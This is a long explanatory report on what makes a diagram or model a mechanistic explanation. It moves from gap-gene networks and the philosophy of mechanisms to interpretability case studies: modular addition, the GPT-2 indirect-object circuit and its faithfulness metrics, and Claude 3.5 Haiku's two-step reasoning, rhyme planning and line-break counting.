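In the fruit fly, gap genes divide the embryo into broad regions before the segment polarity genes act. Four of them, *hunchback*, *Krüppel*, *knirps* and *giant*, repress one another through a dense set of links, and proteins from the mother activate them to different degrees along the embryo. The gap gene network can't be divided into blocks with many links inside and few between them, which would be an obvious way to understand its diagram.

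Its behaviour, however, can be divided into parts. In the front of the embryo, the boundaries between gene regions stay where they formed, while in the rear they shift forwards. Each nucleus in the rear passes through the same sequence of active genes, from *Krüppel* to *knirps* to *giant* to *hunchback*, but starts at a different point. The boundaries therefore move even if no nucleus does, like a wave of spectators standing up in a stadium.

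In *Dynamical modules in metabolism, cell and developmental biology*, Jaeger and Monk (2021) describe how they and Berta Verd explained this difference in 2019. Using a mathematical model of the whole network, they found three overlapping subcircuits, each of which reproduces the pattern in one part of the embryo. All three have the same wiring, known as the AC/DC circuit, which can act as a switch or an oscillator depending on its inputs and the strength of its links. The front subcircuit acts as a switch, while the rear one produces a damped oscillation, which would die away given enough time. The middle one lies on the border between the two behaviours, so a modest change in its links or inputs should move it from one to the other. This can't be inferred from the wiring alone, because all three subcircuits share it.

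Jaeger and Monk therefore propose dividing a system by what it does. They define a dynamical module as a distinct behaviour that persists across a range of conditions. Researchers first identify the behaviour, then look for the parts that produce it. Those parts may also belong to other modules.

For Boolean models, an algorithm can find such modules by listing every state in which the network can settle. *Identifying dynamical modules from genetic regulatory systems* applies this kind of algorithm to a Boolean model of the segment polarity genes. The model has ten steady states; one is the normal pattern, and two others match abnormal patterns from experiments. According to Jaeger and Monk, the modules revealed a symmetry that explains why the network behaves like a switch. Ingolia's inequalities led to a similar explanation.

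For models with continuous quantities, such as the gap gene model, no method guarantees finding every behaviour, and Jaeger and Monk accept that a more basic division might exist. Researchers also have to decide first which behaviours interest them. Blocks of wiring are sometimes the right units. Jiménez and colleagues surveyed model networks that can each do two jobs and found that some had separate parts for each job, some used the same parts for both, and many were in between.

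### Models with many free parameters

The history of the segment polarity model partly answers the objection that a model with 50 adjustable numbers can fit almost anything, so producing stripes proves little. The first version had nearly as many parameters as the second, but none of the values the team tried made it work. The second could not keep its stripes narrow after cell division. Both failures led researchers to change the wiring.

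A more technical version of the objection is that even good data rarely determine the parameters. In 2007, Ryan Gutenkunst and colleagues examined 17 published models from systems biology and found that all were "sloppy", meaning that their behaviour depends strongly on a few combinations of parameters and hardly at all on many others. Experiments can fix the important combinations but leave most individual parameters uncertain, often by orders of magnitude.

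Protein B in the feed-forward loop is an example. Its steady level is β/α, the production rate divided by the loss rate. A measured steady level of 100 fits β = 1 and α = 0.01 just as well as β = 10 and α = 0.1. In both cases, halving production would halve the level, so a biologist can predict this without knowing either parameter. But if production stopped, the level would fall by half in about 69 minutes in the first case and 7 minutes in the second, so the biologist would need another measurement to predict the speed of the decline.

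Gutenkunst and colleagues therefore advised modellers to concentrate on predictions instead of parameters. When they fitted all the parameters in a model of how cells respond to growth factors to data together, the predictions were well constrained even though the individual parameters remained very uncertain. Exact adaptation is an extreme case, because it follows for any positive values of *R* and *k*, although the steady level of activity depends on those values.

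Researchers can find predictions that don't depend on a model's exact parameter values by running it with many parameter sets that fit the data and keeping the results that all of them share. These predictions can still be false. In a kinetic model of the whole sea urchin network with randomly chosen parameters, some predicted effects of disturbing a gene did not depend on the parameters, but only about 48% of these matched experiments. The mismatches suggest that the model has missing or mistaken links, since other parameter values would probably not have removed them.

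## What must a diagram show to count as a mechanistic explanation?

The biologists who modelled stripes and rhythms decided case by case what their diagrams lacked. Philosophers of science have tried to say in general what an explanation has that a description lacks, and many drew their examples from molecular biology and neuroscience. Much of their debate starts from *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000), which defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to an end condition. Entities are parts, such as proteins, and activities are what the parts do, such as binding, pushing or diffusing.

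The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* notes that mechanist philosophers have mostly avoided strict necessary and sufficient conditions. They describe how scientists use the word "mechanism", so a diagram can meet their standard to a greater or lesser degree.

### Parts, activities and gaps

The main example in *Thinking about Mechanisms* is the channel that lets sodium ions into a nerve cell. A rise in voltage across the cell's membrane repels a positively charged part of the channel protein, which rotates and opens a pore. Other parts of the protein move into the pore and make it selective for sodium, and sodium ions flow in. A textbook could shorten this to "voltage → channel → sodium", but a reader would then have to know what each arrow stands for. Machamer and colleagues say the explanation has a gap wherever nobody can name the activity behind an arrow. They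 think more specific verbs should replace general terms like "cause" and "interact".

Each field chooses the lowest level its mechanistic explanations include. Molecular biologists usually stop at molecules and chemical bonds and leave out quantum physics. They also use mechanism schemas, abstract descriptions that they can fill in with known parts and activities. The schema DNA → RNA → protein holds for nearly all life. The schema for retroviruses, RNA → DNA → RNA → protein, is just as abstract but covers far fewer cases, so a diagram's level of detail does not indicate its scope.

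Craver set out stricter conditions in *When mechanistic models explain* (2006). His central case is the set of equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the action potential, the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve cell. The equations reproduced many features of the pulse, but Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that the equations did not explain it. They had pictured "activation particles" moving in the membrane, and no such particles exist. The explanation came later, when other researchers isolated the ion channels, worked out their structure and recorded from single channels.

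Craver calls an account with gaps a mechanism sketch. A gap does little harm if the author marks it with a question mark, but words like "activate", "inhibit", "encode" and "represent", which he calls filler terms, can hide it. Filler terms are acceptable if a reader can replace them with a known process. Otherwise they give only an illusion of understanding. People can draw anything as boxes and arrows, so the format is not evidence of a mechanism. If the boxes and arrows don't match real parts and activities, the diagram is either a redescription or a how-possibly model.

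A how-possibly model describes parts that could produce the behaviour, and a how-actually model describes the parts that do. For example, a person can multiply using two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, but most people do not multiply that way. Olah's toy transcoder was also only a how-possibly model of the original network, because it memorised an input whose numbers that network handled separately.

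To show that a part is real, researchers should be able to detect it with several independent techniques and use it to change other things. To show that it belongs to the mechanism, they can test the connection in both directions. If they block a neuron's sodium channels, the pulse no longer rises, and if they inject current to start a pulse, the channels' conductance changes. Philosophers call this test mutual manipulability.

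A mechanistic explanation also has to cover more than normal operation. Craver includes conditions that prevent or modify the behaviour, and artificial ones that occur only in a laboratory. By-products can also help to decide between models. When a sodium channel opens, a tiny amount of charge moves across the membrane. This seems to do nothing for the nerve's signals, but every model of the channel has to account for it. The standard model accounts for it because its rotating part carries exactly that amount of charge.

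In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011), Kaplan and Craver turned the demand for real parts into a rule for mathematical models. *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021) sets out the rule's two conditions. The model's variables must correspond to identifiable parts, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies among the variables must correspond to causal relations among those parts. A model that breaks the rule may still predict well, but Kaplan and Craver say it redescribes the phenomenon.

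Critics object that a strict reading would rule out any model with a variable that stands for nothing in the cell, although scientists routinely use such variables. Some mechanists also hold that a model explains more as it includes more detail. Craver was more cautious in his earlier paper because he thought a complete description of a mechanism would be useless to human readers.

### Questions about what would be different

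Craver argues that it matters whether a model's parts are real, even if the model predicts correctly. He draws on James Woodward, who argued in 2003 that an explanation lets us answer questions about what would happen if things had been different, especially if somebody intervened. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down would not start one. Craver argues that a model of the mechanism lets us answer more of these questions than a summary of the behaviour does, because it also shows when the usual pattern would break down.

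Woodward's test and the demand for parts can give different results. Snell's law relates the angle at which light enters glass to the angle at which it continues. Someone who changes the first angle or the material can use the law to predict the second angle. Craver accepts that the law explains why a beam bends by a certain amount, but says it merely describes the fact that light bends at all.

Brigandt and colleagues report a biological example from studies of how modellers work. Lignin hardens plant cell walls and makes plants harder to turn into biofuel. Modellers estimated the unknown parameters of the pathway that produces lignin and found a stable relation between certain components and the amount of lignin. An engineer could use this relation to reduce lignin, but it may not explain how the whole pathway works.

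### Running the diagram and leaving things out

William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen argued that scientists who have identified a system's parts and what each one does must still show that the parts together produce the behaviour. For a simple mechanism, scientists can do this by mentally following the arrows in a diagram. For a mechanism like the body's daily clock, they need a mathematical model. Bechtel and Abrahamsen count the model as part of the explanation and call the result a dynamic mechanistic explanation.

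Arnon Levy and Bechtel argued in 2013 that leaving out detail can also help. The feed-forward loop can filter out brief signals whatever molecules it is made of, so an account of that ability loses little by leaving out their names. Levy and Bechtel still count the account as mechanistic because it describes the organisation responsible for the behaviour. It also covers other loops with the same organisation.

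A modeller has to know which details matter. A diagram must show the AND rule to explain why the loop ignores brief signals, but it may be able to omit the molecules' names.

### Explanations from the shape of a network

Philippe Huneman argued in 2010 that some explanations need no mechanism. His example is the claim that a scale-free network keeps working after losing nodes at random. Most of its nodes have few connections, so a random loss will probably miss the hubs. Huneman calls this a topological explanation because it depends on the pattern of connections and does not trace any activity from start to finish.

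In 2014, Nicholaos Jones gave a similar explanation for a weakness of the human immune system. Many of its signalling pathways converge on one type of cell, the CD4+ T cell, and spread out again from it, so the network is shaped like a bow tie with this cell as the knot. HIV attacks this cell, which does more damage than losing almost any other node would.

Both arguments assume that the network will not reorganise itself after a loss, and that a node with many connections matters more to the system's work. The network's shape alone does not establish either assumption. The first argument also depends on the disputed claim that biological networks are scale-free. Some topological properties are too common to explain much. *Network Analyses in Systems Biology* (Green et al., 2018) points out that nearly every network with enough nodes and connections is a "small world", with short paths between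 nodes and tightly connected neighbourhoods. This property therefore cannot explain why one large network behaves differently from another.

Craver argued in *The Explanatory Power of Network Models* (2016) that there is no general answer to whether network models explain. It depends on what they are meant to explain, whether their edges stand for relations that can explain it, and how the models apply to the system. In brain research, for instance, an edge often means only that the activity of two regions rises and falls together during a scan. A third region could be driving both, in which case changing one of the two would not affect the other. Craver and others regard such graphs as descriptive at best, though some philosophers think they sometimes explain.

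### From a network search to a laboratory test

Biologists often use network analysis to find candidates and then test them with older methods. Green and colleagues describe one such case, a 2012 study by Lee and colleagues of an aggressive form of breast cancer. The tumour cells resist doxorubicin, a drug that damages DNA. Many more of them died when the researchers gave them another drug, erlotinib, several hours before the doxorubicin. Giving the drugs in the reverse order did not have this effect.

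Lee and colleagues suspected that erlotinib slowly changed the state of the cells' signalling network. Because thousands of genes had changed their activity, too many to test one by one, they used statistics to narrow the search to four components. The one most closely linked to the effect was a cut form of the protein caspase-8. When they blocked production of caspase-8, the cells were no more sensitive to doxorubicin than other cancer cells. This experiment showed that caspase-8 was a cause, which the statistical correlation alone could not establish.

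Another of their cases shows how a static diagram can mislead. A network diagram of yeast proteins connects Cdc28, which helps control cell division, to nine partners called cyclins. Cdc28 can bind only one cyclin at a time, but the diagram makes all ten proteins look like parts of a single machine. Researchers added data on when the cell makes each protein and found that eight of the nine cyclins appear at different stages of the cell cycle.

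Green and colleagues see a sharper break with mechanistic research in one approach to cancer. Its supporters treat cancer as a stable state that the whole gene network can settle into, instead of looking for a particular broken part. Many different mutations could then lead to the same state, and the best treatment might be to push the network out of it. Nobody has yet modeled all the processes in a real cell this way, so the approach's value for therapy is uncertain.

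### One diagram, several verdicts

The differences between these positions are easier to see on a single drawing. Take the arabinose loop in *E. coli*, drawn as three plain arrows between Crp, AraC and araBAD with no other marks. The fact to explain is its 20-minute delay, which occurs when the araBAD genes start but not when they stop. These verdicts follow from each philosopher's general position:

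| Position | Verdict on the plain drawing | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Machamer, Darden and Craver | A schema, if the reader knows what each arrow stands for | Named activities, with their order and speed |
| Craver; Kaplan and Craver | A sketch whose parts are real | The rule at araBAD, and the conditions that remove the delay |
| Bechtel and Abrahamsen | Parts whose joint behaviour nobody has worked out | An equation for the build-up of AraC, and its solution |
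| Levy and Bechtel | More detail than necessary in the names, too little in the arrows | The AND rule and the slow build-up; the names could go |
| Huneman | No explanation of the delay, but a good one of why the loop cannot oscillate by itself | Nothing, if the drawing omits no feedback |
| Woodward | An answer to whether Crp matters, but not to how the delay would change if the cell lost AraC faster | A formula for the delay |

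None of them would accept the plain drawing as an explanation of the delay. They disagree about what to add partly because they are asking different questions. Craver's additions would explain why this bacterium's genes start late, while Levy and Bechtel's would explain why any loop of this kind has a delay.

Huneman's disagreement with the mechanists is more basic, because he thinks an account can explain without describing any activity. Craver could answer that the argument about oscillation already depends on reading the arrows as causal influences. If they stood for correlations, the lack of a path back to the start would not show anything about what the genes can do.

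The difference between Woodward and Craver matters most for neural networks. Researchers might be able to answer many what-if questions correctly using a replacement model with features that the original network does not have. Each correct answer would count in the model's favor under Woodward's test, but Kaplan and Craver would say that the model does not yet explain the network.

### The debate reaches interpretability

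The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) apply these ideas to AI in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*. They argue that researchers should study complex AI systems as biologists study organisms, by combining many methods to find out how the parts work together. They think methods built to explain single decisions cannot do this. For example, CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, classified an apple as a phone when somebody stuck a label saying "phone" on it. Highlighting the label would show that it mattered but not why. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond to both images and text, which made it easy to explain the mistake and predict similar ones in other pictures.

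Their main example of good practice is the work of Olah's group on curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier. The circuit spans five early layers and has about 50,000 parameters. The researchers traced its connections back to the input and found that simple edge detectors combine into lines and early curves, which then combine into curves. To rule out the possibility that the neurons respond only to certain curved objects, they showed the network artificial curves and found that the responses did not depend on colour or fill.

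One of the researchers then set the weights of a new network by hand so that it followed the same steps. Its responses closely matched those of the original neurons. Kästner and Crook call this a severe test, one the hypothesis would probably have failed if it were false. The match alone would not show that InceptionV1 uses the same steps, but the researchers had also traced them in its weights.

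In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question the contrast that researchers often draw between studying mechanisms and studying behaviour. Researchers need to know a behaviour in detail before they can explain it. Unusual inputs and patterns of failure can also distinguish between algorithms that give the same answers on ordinary inputs.

Researchers also tend to assume that a network has one correct division into parts. A sparse autoencoder may find a few broad features or many narrow ones, depending on the experimenter's choices, and many researchers see this as a sign that they have not yet found the true features. Williams and colleagues reply that biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which is the true level. They would judge a division by how well it supports prediction, intervention and causal understanding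 for a given purpose. But if two descriptions of one network lead to opposite predictions about the same intervention, at least one of them is wrong.

They also point out that "feature" can mean a part of the network or the property of the input that this part represents. A researcher who finds a direction in the activations has found a feature in the first sense, but needs separate evidence to show whether it represents Texas, the American South, or the word "Texas".

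Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, divide the inference from an observation to a mechanism into steps, each of which needs its own evidence. Information may be present in a network without affecting its answers. If changing a component changes the answer, the component is causally relevant, but researchers still need to find its causal role, which is the operation it performs. They may know every component's role but not the organisation, Hu and colleagues' term for how the roles depend on one another.

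Evidence that a component matters to a behavior is not enough to identify its role. For example, when researchers briefly silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, its song breaks down at once, but when they destroy the region permanently, the song recovers. The sudden silencing had disturbed other regions downstream, so the first experiment alone would have exaggerated what the silenced region does. Hu and colleagues advise researchers who want to identify a component's role to state the operation they think it performs and predict which later quantities should change and which should stay the same.

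Their example of organisation comes from mice preparing to move. Both halves of a region of the motor cortex show activity that predicts the coming movement. Each half might maintain this activity independently, or the two might depend on each other. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity quickly returned to the normal pattern. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. This suggests that either half can maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which an experiment on one half alone could not have shown.

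### Six tests for a diagram

The following tests are this report's synthesis, and none of these authors proposed them as a set. A topological explanation cannot pass the third test, and Huneman would say it doesn't have to. A diagram that passes only the fourth can still be useful for control, as the lignin model was.

1. The authors state the phenomenon and a contrast, such as why the arabinose genes start late but stop at once. Without a contrast, they can mistake a property that nearly every network has for an explanation.
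2. Researchers can identify the parts by a method other than the one that produced the diagram.
3. Every edge names an operation, such as "attaches a phosphate to". A word like "activates" is enough only if the reader can replace it with a known process.
4. The diagram leads to correct predictions about interventions that nobody had tried when the authors drew it, including some that should have no effect.
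5. The diagram accounts for failures as well as successes, so a reader can work out when the behaviour will stop or go wrong.
6. The authors state the scope: which systems and inputs the diagram covers, and how large a change it can predict.

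## Which neural network circuits explain behaviour, and which only redescribe it?

Researchers have studied a few circuits closely enough to judge them by the tests for a mechanistic explanation. The most complete account is of a tiny transformer that can only do addition.

### A formula for modular addition

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 goes past 113 by 37. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, and it eventually answered the others correctly too. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists such toy models among the early work that took circuit research from image models to language models.

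The network places each number on a circle. For a number *a*, it computes cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. It then multiplies these values to find the point for the sum:

*cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)*

The sine of the sum has a similar formula. The network compares this point with every possible answer *c* and adds up the results for five frequencies:

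*logit of c ≈ sum over five frequencies of [constant × cos(w(a + b − c))]*

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *a + b − c* is a multiple of 113, so the right answer scores highest. With a single frequency, the closest wrong answer would score 0.998, almost as high. With five frequencies, a wrong answer that scores close to 1 at one frequency usually scores much lower at another.

The formula accounted for about 95% of the variance in the network's logits, and the researchers found the same five frequencies in the weights that produce those logits. The formula also implies that removing one of the five frequencies should worsen the network's performance, while removing everything else should not. Experiments confirmed both predictions, and removing everything else slightly improved performance on sums the network had not seen in training.

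Later work found a second algorithm for the same task. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, showed that networks with a slightly different design use the midpoint between the points for *a* and *b*:

*logit of c ∝ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))*

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre of the circle. If *a* and *b* are on nearly opposite sides, the midpoint is close to the centre and its direction gives little information, so the network must rely on other frequencies. Both algorithms give the right answers, but the network's confidence depends on the difference between *a* and *b* only in the second. A diagram with arrows from two numbers to their sum would fit both algorithms.

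The first formula is a good mechanistic explanation of the network that Nanda and colleagues analysed, but it does not cover every transformer that learns modular addition. They could also check every possible input, which nobody can do with a language model.

### Named roles in the indirect object circuit

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, which picks "Mary" over "John", has no such formula. They sorted its 26 attention heads into seven classes by function. "Name movers", for example, copy whichever name they attend to. To check this, they calculated what each name mover would output if it attended to only one name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

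Other heads detect that "John" occurs twice. They could be passing on either the name itself or its position in the sentence. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with those from sentences where the repeated name was in a different position, the model's preference for "Mary" fell sharply. When they changed the name but kept its position, the preference hardly changed. The heads therefore mainly pass on the position. This is good evidence for a specific operation because the researchers tested a change that should have little effect as well as one that should have a large effect.

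Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to design prompts that would cause errors. If GPT-2 finds the right name by ruling out the repeated one, repeating the right name too should make it fail more often. They inserted an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", and the share of prompts on which the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the share was only 0.4%. The prediction was correct and the test had a proper control, although the researchers admitted that people could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

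The roles assigned to the heads have held up better than the claim that only these heads do the task. On its own, the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's average logit difference. Wang and colleagues then tested whether the circuit and the full model would still behave alike with the same heads removed from both. They did when the researchers removed random heads or a whole class of heads. But when an algorithm searched for the heads whose removal would make the two differ most, their logit differences were up to 3.09 apart, compared with the full model's normal logit difference of 3.56. The full model evidently has ways to find the name that the circuit leaves out.

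The 87% also depends on how researchers measure it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the circuit fixed and changed the ablation. Wang and colleagues had specified the circuit's edges but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges at the specified positions, which matches the original hypothesis better, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit typically favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Ablating at every token position lowered the scores.

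The score even depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. In an invented example, the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging first gives a score of 98%, while dividing first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average about 538%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gives lower scores on the real data as well. Miller and colleagues found that scores for single prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent, so a circuit can have a good average score and still match the model poorly on many prompts.

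Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation method partly defines the circuit's task. Replacing the outputs of attention heads with zeros removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include whatever produces that information. Replacing them with averages from similar sentences preserves it, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. Both methods are valid, but a circuit's score means little without a description of the method used.

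Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied three strict tests to six published circuits:

- Equivalence: the circuit should score higher than the full model about as often as it scores lower.
- Independence: once researchers remove the circuit, the scores of the remaining network should be unrelated to the full model's scores.
- Minimality: removing any of the circuit's edges should matter more than removing an irrelevant edge that researchers have added at random.

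Two circuits built into networks by hand passed all three tests, while the indirect object circuit failed them all. Failing the equivalence test is weak evidence against the roles assigned to the circuit's parts, since a circuit that recovers somewhat less than the full score will usually fail even if every role is right. Failing the independence test is more serious because it means the rest of the network still carries information relevant to the task. Shi and colleagues nevertheless found that the published circuits were far from random selections of edges.

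### Circuits that correct the model's mistakes

All these scores mostly reflect prompts that GPT-2 gets right. In September 2026, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, asked whether circuits also reproduce a model's mistakes. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts. The researchers counted how often four circuits made the same choice as the model, using averages to replace everything outside each circuit:

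| Circuit | Same choice when GPT-2 is right | Same choice when GPT-2 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG, a gradient method, 6,498 edges | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, 256–268 edges | 98.3% | 11.4% |

There are only two names to choose from, so a circuit that does not reproduce one of GPT-2's mistakes gives the right answer. The handmade circuit does this for about 85% of the mistakes.

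This counts against the circuit as an explanation of GPT-2, even though it might look like a strength. A rule that always picks the name that occurs once contains nothing from GPT-2, yet it would match the model on 99.1% of all prompts, compared with about 98.8% for the handmade circuit. Overall agreement therefore cannot distinguish an explanation of the model from a correct solution to the task, but agreement on GPT-2's mistakes can, because the rule reproduces none of them. A circuit that chooses "Mary" in a particular sentence cannot explain why GPT-2 chose "John" there.

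One objection is that mistakes are usually close calls. If the two names have nearly equal scores, a small disturbance can change the winner, so a circuit's failure to reproduce a mistake does not show that it lacks a mechanism. To check this, Zhang and colleagues compared mistakes with correct answers that were equally close. In some tests of multiple-choice science questions, the gap between agreement on correct answers and agreement on mistakes shrank or disappeared. For one circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, agreement on correct answers fell from 80.0% to 46.7% after matching for closeness, below its 54.9% on mistakes. For the indirect object circuits, a gap remained in every setting.

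The researchers also found some of the missing parts. They added 63 combinations of a head and a token position to the handmade circuit. On 26,000 new prompts, the share of mistakes the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41.3% of the mistakes. Biasing the circuit towards the wrong name reproduced 20.4%, with the same drop in agreement on correct answers.

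Some of the added heads carry information about the object in the sentence. When the researchers changed only that information, for example by replacing "bone" with "snack", the expanded circuit switched back to the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts whose mistakes it had newly reproduced. The object is irrelevant to the grammar, so a clean account of the task would leave it out, but it does affect GPT-2, partly through the heads that are supposed to turn attention away from "John".

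The pattern does not hold for every task. When the task was completing the documentation of a Python function, one circuit reproduced 69.4% of the model's mistakes and 65.6% of its correct answers. Even a circuit that reproduces mistakes may not explain them, since it could give the same wrong answers for different reasons. But for the indirect object task, the published circuit is best understood as a partial explanation of how GPT-2 succeeds. The paper that introduced it did not show that it explains how GPT-2 fails.

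### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph for a narrower purpose, to show how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the single prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They found one path through features representing Texas and another that led more directly to the answer. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

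They also suppressed one group of features at a time. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas features but left the "say a capital" features largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for the word "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left Texas largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. This pattern would be unexpected if the model relied on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin. The researchers had chosen the groups and their labels before they measured the effects, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

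Some of these effects are better evidence than others. The intervention method holds early layers at chosen values, so some changes in early features match the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

The experiments are good evidence that a representation of the state helped produce this answer. But a single prompt cannot show whether Haiku takes the same route for smaller cities, how often the shortcut would be enough by itself, or what goes wrong when the model names the wrong capital. The graph for Oakland had the same form, and Birardi and Paulo's swaps between American cities in Gemma 2 2B usually worked, which makes it more plausible that the route is common. Gemma is a different model, though, and a swap shows only that the answer can depend on the state features, not how much it normally does.

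Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are the successes. The Dallas graph is therefore evidence that Haiku can reason in two steps, but not an estimate of how often it does.

### Rhymes chosen before the line

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it replied with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph led back to features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active on the line break, before the model had written any of its line. A model could also rhyme by improvising, writing the line word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end, which is what the researchers had expected to find.

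To test the graph, the researchers suppressed those features and activated one for "green". This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break. They then activated "rabbit" or "green" features in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases. The evidence that a planned word also affects the words before it comes only from individual examples. For instance, when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model replaced "like" with a transition that suited "habit".

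In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen turned this idea into two conditions that a model can fail. In forward planning, a representation causes the model to produce a particular later word. In backward planning, the same representation causes it to write earlier words that prepare for that word. Suppose an Austin feature is active at "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin", and removing it stops the model from writing "Austin". This would be forward planning but probably not backward planning, because the model would write "is" even without the feature.

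The researchers tested open models from the Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the model completes "Someone who handles financial records is" and has to choose "a" or "an" before it gets to "accountant". The largest model usually chose "an" correctly, but did so less reliably when they set its accountant features to zero. Zeroing these features had much less effect when they froze the features in between. So the accountant features mostly worked through other features that promote "an", instead of promoting it directly. On this task, the model works backwards from a planned word, but only to choose the word just before it.

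On rhyming couplets, even the largest models mostly failed the second condition. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the second line end in the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. The researchers then removed the last word from second lines written with and without this change, and had the model complete both while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the words in the altered lines did not lead up to that rhyme any better.

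Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked for Haiku's line-break result in four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. In these tests, any detectable effect came from intervening at or next to the final token before the rhyme, not at the line break. Another test injected a word at the line break and had the model write a whole line. The word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme did not change. Even replacing the model's entire internal state at the line break with the state from a poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

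Jacopin treats this as limiting the original finding rather than refuting it, since the models are far smaller than Haiku and the features came from a different search method. Tests on larger models suggest that size matters but is not the only factor. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the coming rhyme from a model's activations. The largest model in each of the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families was the only one in which the line break held clearly more information about the rhyme than later positions did. However, a probe can detect information that the model never uses. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that intervening at the line break could change the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size.

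The negative results make the positive one more informative, because they show that not every model that can rhyme meets the conditions. They also limit its scope, since the Haiku experiments are evidence of planning only in some poems by one model. Lindsey and colleagues found features for the planned word in only about half the poems they examined, and they don't know whether the model improvised in the others or their method missed the features.

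### Ten features and one curve

The last case began with an attribution graph and ended with a simpler description. Many documents have lines of limited width, so a model that continues them has to predict where each line breaks. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one example, the current line has 42 characters, the limit is about 50, and the likely next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop. The word doesn't fit, so the model has to start a new line, and it has to work this out without being given character counts.

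In the graph, features for the width of the previous line and the position in the current line feed into features for the distance to the limit. These combine with features for the next word to predict a line break. The steps are sensible, but many of the features overlap. For example, ten features cover the position in the line, each active over its own range, such as 35–55 or 45–65 characters.

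Gurnee and colleagues found that the ten features are points along one continuous curve. They averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150, and the averages formed a twisting curve that lies almost entirely in six dimensions. Two or three neighbouring features are active at a time, and their strengths give a position between them. The model's activations for line width form a similar curve.

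An attention head compares the two by rotating one curve against the other. A simple circle shows the idea. If each character corresponds to an angle *δ*, the count is *i*, the width is *n*, and the head rotates the circle by *m* characters, then:

*attention score ∝ cos((n − i − m) × δ)*

The score peaks when exactly *m* characters remain, whatever the line width. Modular addition used a similar comparison of angles. In this simplified version, the score is the same at equal distances on either side of the peak, so one head alone cannot measure the remaining space. One of the real heads similarly gives much the same output with 5 characters left as with 17. After finding the first such head, the researchers predicted that there would be others, and they found sets of about three heads, each with a different offset.

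The researchers then changed the model's count directly by moving its activations along the curve, and this changed whether it predicted a line break. They also predicted that inserting "@@" into ordinary prose would disrupt the count, because some of the counting heads, which normally attend to the previous line break, can attend to "@@" instead in records of changes to computer code. The insertion did disrupt the count. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect. The few that disrupted the prediction badly were mostly code symbols, and the disruption was related to how far a string drew attention away from the line break.

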